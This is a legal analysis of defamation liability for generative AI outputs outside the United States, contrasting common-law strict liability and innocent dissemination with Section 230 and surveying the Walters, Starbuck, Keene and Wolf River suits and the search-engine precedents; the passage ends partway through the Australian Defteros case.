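# Defamation liability for generative AI outside the United States

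## What a defamation claim requires and how a model comes to defame someone

Defamation law protects reputation by giving a person a remedy when someone else communicates a damaging statement about them. Judges developed it over several centuries with human speakers in mind. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, companies have offered the public systems that write fluent text about almost anyone, and some of that text is false. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives two early examples, in which ChatGPT generated false claims that an American law professor had sexually assaulted students and that an Australian mayor had served time in jail for bribery.

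In the United States, debate over who is liable for such statements starts with Section 230, which bars treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else. Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union have no protection that broad, so older rules matter more there. The European cases rely on national personal-rights law and on data protection law. Australia, England and the common-law provinces of Canada share defamation law inherited from English judges, and a claim in any of them begins with the same few elements.

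### The elements of a claim

In *Grant v. Torstar Corp* (2009), a newspaper case, the Supreme Court of Canada listed three things a claimant must prove. The words must be defamatory, meaning that they would tend to lower the claimant's reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person. They must refer to the claimant. And the defendant must have published them, which in defamation law means communicating them to at least one person other than the claimant. Even a letter to a single employer counts as publication. People who ask a chatbot about themselves and find a false accusation therefore have no claim until someone else has seen it.

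Once the claimant has proved the three elements, the court presumes that the statement is false and that it caused damage. A defendant who wants to rely on truth must prove that the statement was substantially true. In American law, by contrast, the claimant must plead and prove falsity, as Mondaq's *Defamation in academia* notes. The presumption of damage has weakened in England and Wales and most of Australia, which now apply a serious harm threshold. The claimant must prove that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) treats this threshold as one of the conditions for suing the operator of an AI system in England.

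The claimant also need not show that the defendant meant any harm or was careless, so lawyers call defamation a tort (a civil wrong) of strict liability. The High Court of Australia explained how far this goes in *Fairfax Media Publications Pty Ltd v Voller* (2021). Three media companies had posted news stories on their Facebook pages, and members of the public had written comments underneath about Dylan Voller, the subject of some of the stories. The court rejected the companies' argument that publishing words requires an intention to communicate those particular words. It was enough that the companies had voluntarily taken part in the process of communication by inviting and facilitating comments, whether or not they knew what the comments said. The judges cited older authorities, including an English case of 1728 in which a printer's employee whose only job was to "clap down" the press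 was liable for a libel he had never read.

The rule is this strict because it focuses on the harm to the claimant. A reader who believes a false accusation thinks less of its target whether the publisher lied, made an honest mistake or never looked at the text. Under this rule alone, an AI company cannot defend a claim by showing that it did not know what its model would write.

### Booksellers and innocent dissemination

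The rule would be too harsh if it applied to everyone who handles a text. Suppose a shop sells a memoir that falsely accuses a doctor of killing a patient. The author and the publishing house are primary publishers because they wrote, edited or knowingly issued the statement, and they are liable without proof of fault. The bookseller also communicated the accusation by selling copies, but the law classes the bookseller as a secondary publisher, someone who only helps to distribute another's statement, and allows them the defence of innocent dissemination.

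The defence goes back to *Emmens v Pottle* (1885), an English appeal about newspaper sellers. *Law of Libel*, a press report of the time in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, records that they had sold a paper called *Money* in the ordinary way of trade, and that the jury accepted that they neither knew of the libel in it nor had been negligent in failing to find it. The court excused them. A distributor using the defence must show that it did not know of the libel, that its ignorance was not due to its own negligence, and that it had no reason to think the publication was likely to contain a libel. Judges later extended the defence to circulating libraries, booksellers and messengers, but never to primary publishers.

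The English court in *Godfrey v Demon* (1999), an early internet case, observed that a distributor in England has to prove its innocence, whereas in America the claimant has to prove that the distributor was not innocent. A distributor can also lose this defence. If the doctor sends the bookshop proof that the accusation is false and the shop keeps selling the memoir, it can no longer plead ignorance. Australia and the United Kingdom now have statutory versions of the defence with their own conditions.

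The High Court of Australia has acknowledged that the defence of innocent dissemination rests on no deep principle. Judges created it because the publication rule would otherwise have looked unjust. A bookseller who succeeds in the defence has still published the libel, but the law excuses the publication. Courts therefore have little theory to guide them in a chatbot case. A company that runs a chatbot resembles the bookseller, since no employee reads an answer before it reaches the user. But in the newspaper sellers' case, Lord Esher excused the defendants because they "did not compose the libel" and had neither written nor printed it. A chatbot's operator cannot easily say the same, because its own system composed the sentence and there may be no other author. Wills, who has compared how English and Canadian libel law would treat language models, warns that minor differences between old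 precedents could have significant consequences once courts apply them to generated text.

### How a model produces a false statement about a person

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each based on the question and what it has already generated. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, stress that such a model does not generally copy from any particular work. It can be accurate about people who appear often in its training data, but for those who appear rarely it may fall back on a "best guess", meaning a statistical association rather than a human hunch.

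In an example from Lemley, a law professor, an older version of ChatGPT stated that he had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He had done no such thing, but he had written academic articles about trade secrets, and the model had perhaps connected his name with the subject and the subject with the wrongdoing. Such false statements read just like true ones because the model reproduces the features of a real report, including quotations attributed to reputable newspapers and titles of articles that do not exist.

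Models have improved since 2023, and many systems now search the web first and have the model write an answer from the pages they find. This reduces guessing but can cause other errors. An invented case shows the range of possible errors. Someone asks an AI system about Ines Harrowby, an accountant who has never broken the law.

- Pure invention. No document anywhere connects Harrowby with a crime. The model answers that a court fined her in 2019 for stealing from clients, and cites a newspaper article that nobody wrote.
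- Merging two people. A different Ines Harrowby, in another city, went to prison for fraud. The answer gives the accountant's firm and career, then the other woman's conviction.
- Misreading a source. Harrowby testified for the prosecution when one of her clients stood trial for fraud. The system retrieves an accurate report of the trial, and its summary states that she was convicted.
- Accurate repetition. An angry former client has written on a blog that Harrowby steals. The charge is a lie. The system retrieves the post and faithfully reports that Harrowby steals from her clients.

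These errors do Harrowby the same injury, but they differ in where the falsehood came from, and so in how plausibly a company can call it somebody else's statement. When the system invents the claim outright, the company has no one else to attribute it to. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law*, an American think-tank essay, notes that this also leaves the victim with no earlier human accuser, so the usual advice to sue the original speaker doesn't help. When a system merges two people, every detail may come from a true record, yet no source ever said of the accountant what the answer says of her. Misreading is similar, but because there is a real article, often linked beside the summary, the company can more easily describe itself as a guide to other people's material.

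The company's best case is one where its system accurately repeats an accusation that a person made first. But under the common law's repetition rule, repeating a libel has the same legal consequences as originating it, even if the repeater attributes it to someone else. The Supreme Court of Canada thought the rule particularly important on the internet, where defamatory material spreads quickly from site to site. A company whose system repeats a blogger's lie therefore still needs a defence of its own. Because the lie came from the blogger, the company can argue that it was a secondary publisher, or an intermediary, meaning a service that carries, stores or finds material supplied by others.

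### Readers and defendants

A false statement shown to one user in a private chat seems to count as publication, though some have argued that it does not, and the system may never produce the same words again. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argues at Reason that defamation law has always covered one-to-one communications such as personal letters, telephone calls and notes on a former employee's record. His view fits the definition that courts outside America use. The harder part of a private-chat claim is proving that anyone thought worse of the claimant. In the American case of Walters v OpenAI, the only recipient was a journalist. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) recounts that the journalist had seen several warnings about accuracy and concluded that the output was false before acting on it.

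A false statement can do great damage even if only one person reads it, depending on who that person is. Addleshaw Goddard gives the hypothetical example of a bank's compliance staff using generative AI for background checks. Someone wrongly flagged could lose a bank account or a large transaction, and their claim for compensation would be substantial.

Publication is easier to prove when the statement appears in a public post. A user may paste the chatbot's answer into a social network, or the operator may have set the chatbot to post its replies there. With a search summary, the operator shows the statement to everyone who types a similar query, including people who never chose to consult a chatbot. The summary's wording can change from one search to the next, so a claimant needs dated copies and some evidence that other people saw the same wording.

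A claimant cannot sue the program itself, because it has no legal personality. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded from this that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system in the way that an employer is for an employee, since vicarious liability requires another legal person who committed the wrong. The Taskforce is an expert group whose statements on English law are influential but do not bind courts. On this reasoning, a company can be liable for a program's defamatory output only through its own act of publishing.

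That leaves four possible defendants. The first two are the developer that trained the model and the operator that offers it to the public, which may be the same company. The third is a user who repeats an output, who publishes it again and can be sued like anyone else who repeats a libel. Not knowing that the statement was untrue is not in itself a defence. The fourth is the original source, which is worth suing if the system accurately repeated its lie but is not at fault if the system misread a true report.

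The line between developer and operator is unsettled. In its draft statement, the Taskforce asked whether the creator of an autonomous system is a primary or a secondary publisher of what the system generates. In its final statement of 2026, it asks instead whether a party "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A party is more likely to meet that test if it manually reviews the output before release, or if it deliberately uses the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* describes the result as a scale, with commercial publishers that use AI to fill their websites at one end and a developer that has merely licensed its model at the other. Such a developer could argue, as the media companies in the Voller case unsuccessfully did, that it is more like the firm that sells paper to a newspaper. That argument is stronger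 for the developer than it was for the media companies, but it doesn't help a company that both trains a model and runs the chatbot.

### Whether a machine's text can defame

A more radical defence is that a model's output is not a statement at all. On this argument, a program that predicts words has no beliefs and asserts nothing, so its text has no meaning that could injure anyone. In *The Defamation Machine*, Grimmelmann takes seriously the question of whether an AI can produce meaning or have knowledge. But Grimmelmann adds that lawyers do not have to accept the philosophers' answers, because the law has long treated corporations as capable of defamation even though they have no minds either.

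Common-law courts ask what the words would convey to an average reasonable reader, regardless of the author's state of mind. According to an article at Lawfare, people give meaning to AI-generated text even though the programs appear to have "no self to express". Harrowby's clients would do so if they read that she had stolen from them.

Context can still defeat a claim because it shapes what a reader understands. Volokh, in an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models*, gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for a short story in which a named man is convicted of a crime. That user knows the result is fiction, but a user who asks a factual question has no such reason to discount the answer. Operators would like their standing warnings about inaccuracy to have a similar effect. Addleshaw Goddard doubts that these warnings help much against a third party who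 never agreed to them, and suggests that they begin to look like an admission in a libel claim. The better view is probably that a warning is one part of what the reader sees, and that it counts for less the more the operator presents its product as a source of reliable answers.

Whether a model can know anything matters more in the United States, where a public figure must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was. Under strict liability, a primary publisher's knowledge is irrelevant. A secondary publisher's knowledge does matter, but the court would ask whether anyone had told the people who run the company about the false statement, and what those people did next.

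## Section 230 and the American lawsuits against AI companies

In the 1990s two courts in New York applied the old distinction between publishers and booksellers to online services. In 1991 one court classed CompuServe, which did not review posts in its forums, as a distributor. In 1995 the other held that Prodigy was a publisher of its users' posts, largely because it screened its message boards for offensive material. Moderating a forum therefore put a service at greater risk of liability. Congress reversed the Prodigy result in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

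Section 230(c)(1), quoted in *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025), bars courts from treating the provider or user of an interactive computer service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" offered over the internet.

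Courts read these words broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisements and told the company so, but the abusive calls continued. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 made America Online immune even for the period after he complained. In England or Australia, a distributor that ignored such a complaint would risk losing the defence of innocent dissemination.

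### Whether the statute covers a model's answer

Suppose a chatbot tells an American user that Ines Harrowby, the accountant in the earlier example, stole from her clients, and she sues the company that runs it. To use Section 230, the company must meet three conditions. First, it must provide an interactive computer service, which easily describes a chatbot that many people reach over the internet. Second, her claim must treat the company as a publisher or speaker, which a defamation claim does by its nature. Third, someone else must have provided the accusation. Most of the argument is about this last condition. Because the statute counts anyone responsible "in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it, the company fails this condition if it helped create or develop the accusation, even if others helped too.

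Courts usually apply the test from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), under which a service loses its protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The case concerned a website for finding flatmates, which required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then matched them by their answers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the site had helped to develop the discriminatory preferences it had asked for, but was immune for whatever users chose to write in an open comments box.

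For Harrowby, the answer depends on the kind of error. If the model invented the theft, confused her with her namesake or misread the trial report, it created the defamatory part. The accusation comes from another provider only if the model faithfully reports the angry client's blog post. If the statute applies in that case, it overrides the common law's repetition rule.

Eugene Volokh argues that Congress meant to protect companies that carry other people's messages and gave no immunity to companies whose software composes messages that no third party expressed. He and Bambauer take the same view in *Can AI Libel You?*, a discussion of the Starbuck case. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover generative AI, although a court would give more weight to the text than to what legislators say about it decades later.

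The contrary argument is that a model's statements about real people derive from text that other people wrote, and that a search summary draws on pages the system has just retrieved. Courts have let search companies process such material quite heavily without losing their immunity. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google result ran together fragments of two neighbouring entries in a legal digest, so that "indecency with a child" appeared just before Colin O'Kroley's name. He had never faced such a charge. The appeals court still held Google immune, because the words came from a third party and Google had only shortened and displayed them. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), another appeals court extended the immunity to map pins that Google had generated from location details supplied by fraudulent locksmiths. A company could argue that an AI summary is a more elaborate search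 snippet.

An AI company could also argue that a chatbot writes nothing until a user asks. This argument is strong if the user tells the system to write that Harrowby is a thief, since the accusation is then the user's, but weak if the user asks whether she has ever been in trouble, because the user has then supplied only a name and a topic, and any accusation comes from the system.

The snippet cases are the companies' best support, but someone else had written every word on the screen in O'Kroley's case, whereas a generated summary consists of new sentences. Because the definition depends on who created or developed the information, it helps the company little that the model learned from other people's writing. A journalist who reads widely and then misreports a trial is still the author of the mistake. Section 230 probably leaves companies exposed when their systems invent, merge or misread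 information, and may protect them when a system accurately repeats someone else's allegation.

Even a company that qualifies for Section 230 may now get less protection from it than before. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held, in litigation against social media companies, that the statute is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a collection of Techdirt posts, object that the statute's main practical value had been in getting weak cases dismissed as early as possible.

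### Fault under the First Amendment

American defendants have another protection, which applies no matter who composed the text. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech bars a public official from winning damages for a falsehood about official conduct without proof of "actual malice". Later decisions extended the rule to public figures. Actual malice means knowing or reckless falsehood, not spite or mere carelessness. The claimant must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil claims normally require.

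Private claimants have less to prove. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states may set their own standard for these claimants as long as they require some fault. Most require negligence, meaning a failure to take the care a reasonable publisher would. Under *Gertz*, if the statement concerns a public matter, a claimant who proves only negligence must also show actual injury and cannot obtain punitive damages.

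Even if a company loses its argument under Section 230, it is much better off in America than under the strict liability of the common law elsewhere, because an American claimant must identify something the company did wrong. With a chatbot, the evidence has to concern either how the company built and tested the system or what its staff did after somebody complained.

### Walters v OpenAI

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist at the firearms site AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money as its treasurer. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of foreign AI defamation disputes, notes that Walters had never been treasurer and that the real complaint contained no such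 charge. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found the answer suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. The court refused to dismiss the claim in January 2024. But on 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, a decision made without a trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. She relied on three independent grounds, none of them Section 230. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the main passages of her decision.

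Cason first held that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it to state actual facts. ChatGPT's training data ended before the lawsuit was filed. Riehl knew from experience that the system produced fictional answers, had seen repeated warnings that it might be wrong, and did not believe the accusation. AEI, an American think tank, quotes OpenAI's terms of service, which instruct users not to treat output as "a sole source of truth or factual information".

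Cason also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent because OpenAI knew it would make things up. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, since no amount of care would then protect a company that operated a language model from liability. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. As a public figure, he had to prove actual malice in any case, and OpenAI's expert gave uncontradicted testimony that the company's efforts to reduce such errors led the industry.

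Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He conceded at his deposition that he had suffered no actual loss. He could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, or presumed damages because he had admitted that the statement had not harmed him.

This was a very weak claim, and the ruling is a poor guide to stronger ones. Goldman points out that if disclaimers alone were enough, there would be no more lawsuits of this kind. But Cason relied on the warnings together with what one well-informed reader knew about the system and the case. A landlord checking a prospective tenant's name might have read the same warning and still believed the answer. Volokh has argued that OpenAI cannot advertise how well its model does in difficult exams and then tell a court that its output is nonsense nobody would believe. The negligence ruling is likely to have more influence,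 though Goldman objects that measuring care by industry practice lets the largest company set its own legal standard, which smaller rivals may struggle to meet.

### The lawsuits against Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, says he told Google about its errors long before he sued. In December 2023 he learned that its chatbot Bard was linking him to a notorious white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging the company and its chief executive, and exchanged emails with an employee, who eventually wrote that she had tried to help but failed, and had resigned. In the summer of 2025 he sent two letters to Google's legal department. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made after that, between August and October. The statements included claims that women had accused him of rape, that he had shot a man in the leg, and that he had abused a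 former wife, though he has no former wife. Google does not contend that any of the statements is true.

Starbuck had already sued Meta because its chatbot had placed him at the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. That case settled in August 2025, and 報新聞 reports that Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and false outputs. Google contested his suit, and on 24 July the Delaware judge refused to dismiss the claim in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026).

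Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion, and the court did not mention it in its opinion. The company argued only that Starbuck had failed to properly allege publication, actual malice and damage, and it assumed for the motion that an AI output "can be defamatory". Google did not give up the Section 230 argument by omitting it, since a defendant can usually plead it later. The company may have wanted to avoid an early adverse precedent on the question that matters most to the industry, but it has not given its reasons.

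To show publication, Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had received false statements, and that two people had approached him about statements they had received from Google's AI. He also relied on an answer from the AI that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on a system he calls a habitual liar. Adams allowed the allegation because Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether the claimant could conceivably succeed. She was equally lenient about an output that described a "deliberate, engineered bias" in the AI against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Neither output is likely to be strong evidence at trial, because a model can fabricate information about its own design or audience as easily as it can fabricate a criminal record.

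The letters to the legal department are better evidence. To prove actual malice against a company, a claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication knew the statement was false or were reckless about whether it was. It is not obvious who those people are when a model writes the text. Google said that Starbuck should have notified the engineers who control the outputs. Adams would not assume that the legal department had no responsibility for the outputs, and thought the letters might have identified the statements at issue and Google might then have done nothing. Discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, may show who read the letters and what they could have done.

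Google also relied on *Walters* and on its own accuracy warnings. Adams answered that the Georgia court had ruled after discovery and knew which warnings the reader had seen, whereas she had no reliable evidence of what Google showed the people who read about Starbuck. She added that a claimant in Delaware does not have to prove that the reader believed the statement. Google also argued that Tennessee law applied and does not presume harm. Adams found that Starbuck's account of his distress, including his fear of an attack on his family, was enough under either state's law.

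James Keene, an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, makes a similar argument about notice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above Google's search results, listed him as serving life without parole, and that a later one gave his crime as the murder of three women. The summary cited Wikipedia, whose article contained no such claim. In the series, Keene has to win the confidence of a suspected serial killer in prison, so the system may have confused the two men. Keene complained within days, and he says Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI platform.

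According to Mealey's' *Google* (2026), Google argued in a January 2026 brief that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews to convey facts, given the disclaimers attached to them. Google nonetheless puts these summaries at the top of the page in answer to people's questions. In September Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed, finding that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. Bot Mutiny, a small blog, does not mention a Section 230 defence, but its account is too short to show that Google never raised one. The court treats Keene as a limited public figure, so he must prove actual malice. In his amended complaint of 14 October, he adds statements from as late as 28 September 2026, including one that called him a former drug "kingpin", and argues that Google's failure to correct the errors for seventeen months shows at least recklessness.

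Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel installer in Minnesota, is the strongest claimant of the four because it is apparently not a public figure and can point to lost sales. If it is a private figure, it need only prove negligence. The company alleges that an AI Overview said the state attorney general was suing it for misleading customers, and that none of the pages Google cited reported such a lawsuit. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a customer raised the accusation on 5 March 2025 and then cancelled a $150,000 contract, even though Wolf River's chief executive had said it was false.

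The only reported ruling in the case concerns which court should hear it. Google tried to move the case from state to federal court, where large companies generally prefer to defend themselves. It had thirty days to do so after learning that the claim exceeded $75,000. Wolf River had served its complaint in March 2025 with a letter claiming losses of $24.7 million, but Google waited until June. In January 2026 the federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts only because Google had missed the deadline, without considering Section 230 or whether the summary was defamatory. As of mid-November, 報新聞 had found no report of a later ruling in the case, and no award of damages in any of the disputes it surveyed.

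### Foreign judgments in American courts

American law also affects people who sue elsewhere. Someone who wins damages in London or Sydney against a company with assets in California may need an American court to enforce the judgment, which the SPEECH Act of 2010 makes difficult. Congress passed the act after complaints about "libel tourism". In the best-known example, a Saudi businessman won a default judgment in London against Rachel Ehrenfeld, a New York writer, over a book about terrorist financing that had sold 23 copies in England.

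The Act allows an American court to enforce a foreign defamation judgment if the foreign law protected speech at least as well as the First Amendment and the law of the state where the American court sits, or if the claimant would have won under those American rules anyway. The claimant must prove that one of these conditions is met and that the foreign court had jurisdiction over the defendant by American standards. For online services, the judgment must also be consistent with Section 230.

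In *Trout Point Lodge v. Handshoe* (2013), the owners of a hotel in Nova Scotia tried to collect a Canadian judgment from a blogger in Mississippi. A federal appeals court refused to enforce it. Canadian law requires the defendant to prove that a statement is true, so it protected the blogger less than American law would have. The owners also had not shown that a Mississippi court would have found him liable.

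An English judgment over a chatbot's answer would meet the same obstacles. If Harrowby won in London under strict liability, the English court would not have needed to decide whether the company was negligent. In California she would have to show that an American court would have found fault, perhaps with evidence that nobody had collected for the first trial. She would also have to persuade the judge that Section 230 does not cover generated text. If she failed, she would normally have to pay the company's legal fees.

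The Act binds only American courts. It does not protect money that a company holds abroad, and it does not stop a foreign court from ordering the company to change what it shows users in that country or fining it for disobeying. This considerably limits what the Act can do for a company such as Google, which has offices and customers in all the jurisdictions considered here.

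## How English, Canadian and Australian courts treated search engines

Someone who sues an AI company in London, Vancouver or Melbourne does not have to overcome Section 230, but still has to show that the company published the words. Both sides will rely on search engine cases to argue this point. For each result, a search engine usually displays a linked title and a snippet, a short extract that software takes from the page. Nobody at the company reads the snippet before the user does. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, suggest thinking of search engines as "small language models", with queries in place of prompts.

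Courts have disagreed about whether a search company publishes its snippets. A company that did not publish the words needs no defence, perhaps even after a complaint, whereas one that published them as a distributor has to prove innocent dissemination.

### England: snippets and noticeboards

In *Metropolitan International Schools Limited v Designtechnica Corporation*, Eady (2009) held that Google had not published a snippet that appeared in its search results. Metropolitan International Schools sold distance-learning courses in computer game design under the name Train2Game. In March 2009 a user of an American technology forum started a thread accusing it of fraud. The company said that for some weeks anyone who searched Google for the name saw the words "Train2Game new SCAM for Scheidegger" (Scheidegger was an earlier name of the company) as the third and fourth results. It sued the forum's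 owner and Google, and Google challenged the claim before trial.

Eady started from a rule he had laid down three years earlier for internet service providers, that a publisher must be knowingly involved in the process of publication and not merely play a passive role. The user chose the search terms and the software produced the results, with no Google employee taking part. Eady therefore held that Google had not caused the snippet to appear "in any meaningful sense" and was only a facilitator.

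Eady compared the search engine to a library catalogue. People who compile a list of titles are not liable for what the books say, but the repetition rule could make them liable if they add a note that a book accuses a living politician of corruption. Google's snippet looked more like the annotated catalogue because it repeated the accusation. Eady distinguished the snippet only on the ground that a human compiler consciously chooses the wording of a note and a web-crawling program does not.

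The school had complained to Google, which had blocked the web addresses it identified from google.co.uk. Eady held that the complaint did not make Google a publisher while it was making these efforts. Unlike a website's owner, who can delete a page, a search engine has no simple way to stop particular words from reappearing. When Google's solicitor searched for "train", "game" and "scam" together, only one of the first ten results concerned the school. The others included a story about a train quota scam, so a filter on those words would have hidden a great deal of lawful material. The judge also considered that a person with a genuine grievance would have a remedy, at least in theory, against whoever posted the original accusation online.

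That remedy exists only if the snippet accurately reflects its source. In *Budu v BBC* (2010), another English judge considered a snippet that allegedly gave a BBC article a worse meaning than the article had. SCL's *Internet Libel* reports that she thought it would not be "appropriate or just" to hold the original publisher responsible for an allegation that arose only because the snippet took words out of context. The two decisions may leave the victim of a distorted snippet with nobody to sue. If an English court applied both to AI summaries, Ines Harrowby would have no claim against anyone when a summary of an accurate report on her client's trial wrongly stated that she had been convicted.

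The Court of Appeal took a stricter view of a different Google service. Anonymous readers commenting on a blog called London Muslim had accused Payam Tamiz, who had been in the news as a local election candidate, of dealing drugs and stealing from his employers. Google, which hosted the blog on its Blogger platform, received his letter of complaint in early July 2011 but did not forward it to the blogger until 11 August. The blogger deleted the comments three days later.

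In *Tamiz v Google Inc*, the judge who had decided the snippet case compared Google to the owner of a wall that vandals had covered with graffiti overnight. On appeal, Richards (2013) found a noticeboard the better comparison, because Google provided the board on its own terms, with design tools and a service for displaying advertisements, and could easily take down a notice. In *Byrne v Deane* (1937), the Court of Appeal had found evidence that the people in charge of a golf club had published a verse pinned to its wall, because they knew about it and left it there. By the same reasoning, Google might become the publisher of a comment if it left the comment up for more than a reasonable time after a complaint, and five weeks was arguably too long.

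Tamiz still lost because the court considered his claim too trivial to continue, according to *Google can be liable as publisher*, a note from the barristers' chambers 5RB. But the judges doubted that the statutory version of innocent dissemination would have protected Google after the complaint. The blog post *Tamiz v Google* (2013) quotes their remark that it might not have been an "unassailable defence".

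Richards did not overrule the snippet decision, and he accepted that a host can remove material more readily than a search engine can. But his reasons for refusing to class Google as a primary publisher would not help an AI company much. Google had not created the blogs and had no prior knowledge of their contents or effective control over them. The bloggers did not act on its behalf or in its name. A company whose model writes answers under the company's own brand can truthfully say it did not know what the answer would be. It will find it harder to claim that it did not create the answer, that it had no effective control over it, or that the model did not act on its behalf or in its name.

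### Canada: links and snippets

In *Crookes v Newton* (2011), Wayne Crookes claimed that Jon Newton had defamed him by linking to defamatory pages in an article on Newton's website. The Supreme Court of Canada held that Newton had not published those pages by linking to them. Justice Abella, writing for six of the nine judges, reasoned that readers learn from a link that something exists but not what it contains, and that the person who adds the link does not control the linked page. According to the High Court of Australia's account of the case in *Google LLC v Defteros* (2022), two other judges would have treated a link as publication if the text around it endorsed the linked material.

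Abella distinguished linking to a libel from repeating it. Search snippets do repeat words from the page, and four years later, in *Niemela v. Malamas*, a British Columbia trial judge had to decide whether that made Google a publisher (Fenlon, 2015). Glenn Niemela, a Vancouver lawyer, had received harassing calls and extortion attempts, and someone had attacked him on two complaints websites. A search for his name produced a snippet that began "He's a scam artist and steals from his clients". Google voluntarily removed 146 web addresses from its Canadian site, but Niemela wanted it to block them worldwide and also sued it for defamation.

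Niemela failed on both. Fenlon refused the worldwide order partly because more than 90 per cent of the English-language searches for Niemela's name came from Canada, where Google had already acted. Niemela also conceded that Section 230 and the SPEECH Act would prevent Google from complying in the United States.

The judge followed the English approach on the defamation claim. Mondaq's *Right to be forgotten* reports that she called Google's algorithm a "passive instrument" and relied on cases that required a deliberate act of publication. According to Cyber Libel Updates' *Niemela v. Malamas, 2015 BCSC 1024*, she found that Google was not aware of the snippets and could not realistically have been.

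*Niemela* is probably the best Canadian precedent for an AI company, but lack of awareness does not normally stop someone from being a publisher. In another British Columbia decision that year, about readers' comments on the *National Post*'s website, Justice Burke agreed that the cases seemed to require "an active or deliberate act". Canadian Media Lawyers' *Weaver v Corcoran 2015 BCSC 165* quotes her one concern, which was how to apply those cases to a newspaper, since it provides content and is not merely an internet service provider. An appeal court set aside her judgment in 2017 and ordered a new trial, but a claimant could raise the same concern about a chatbot. Under Quebec's own civil law, a court found Google liable over a search result in *A.B. v Google* (2023).

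### Australia and Hong Kong: taking part in publication

By the time of *Niemela*, an Australian court had already rejected the English approach. Milorad Trkulja, who was shot in a Melbourne restaurant in 2004, later discovered that a Google image search for his name displayed his photograph with those of alleged gangland criminals. In 2012 a jury found Google liable, and Justice Beach upheld the verdict. Beach pointed out that the law has always been able to treat newsagents and libraries as publishers, although they also play a passive part in distributing a libel. He added that search engines, though automated, operate "precisely as intended by those who own them".

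*Yeung v Google* (2014), in Hong Kong, concerned autocomplete, which suggests how a user might finish a query. When users typed the name of Albert Yeung, an entertainment tycoon, Google suggested adding the names of triads, the territory's criminal gangs. Google argued that its software merely reflected what other people had searched for. The judge thought Yeung had a good arguable case that Google was a publisher, since it had built a system to recombine other people's words and display the result. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had allowed a similar claim the year before. The Hong Kong court decided only whether Yeung could sue Google there, not whether Google was liable. But the case may be the closest of these precedents to an AI case, because an autocomplete suggestion need not appear on any web page.

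In *Google v Duffy* (2017), an appeal court in South Australia held Google liable for search snippets from a complaints site that accused Janice Duffy, a researcher in Adelaide, of stalking psychics. The court found that Google had published both the snippets and the pages they linked to, because the snippets invited the reader to click for more. Chief Justice Kourakis compared Google to someone who sticks a note on a book saying "go to page 56 to read interesting gossip about X".

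Trkulja's second lawsuit, which reached the High Court in 2018, concerned autocomplete suggestions and image search results for Melbourne's criminal underworld that included his picture. A lower court had thrown out the claim as hopeless, but the High Court reinstated it. The judges accepted that search results can themselves defame someone, and considered it "strongly arguable" that Google had published them.

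The High Court decided a search-engine claim in *Defteros*. In 2004 prosecutors charged George Defteros, a Melbourne criminal lawyer, with conspiracy and incitement to murder, but they dropped the charges the next year. In 2016 a search for his name still brought up a link to an article in *The Age* headed "Underworld loses valued friend at court". The trial judge found that the article portrayed him as a friend of criminals. Defteros did not claim that the search result itself defamed him. His firm asked Google to remove the link, Google refused, and about 150 people then clicked through to the article.

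The trial judge awarded him A$40,000. She considered Google less like a library catalogue than a librarian who fetches a book and bookmarks the right page. The High Court of Australia disagreed by five votes to two.

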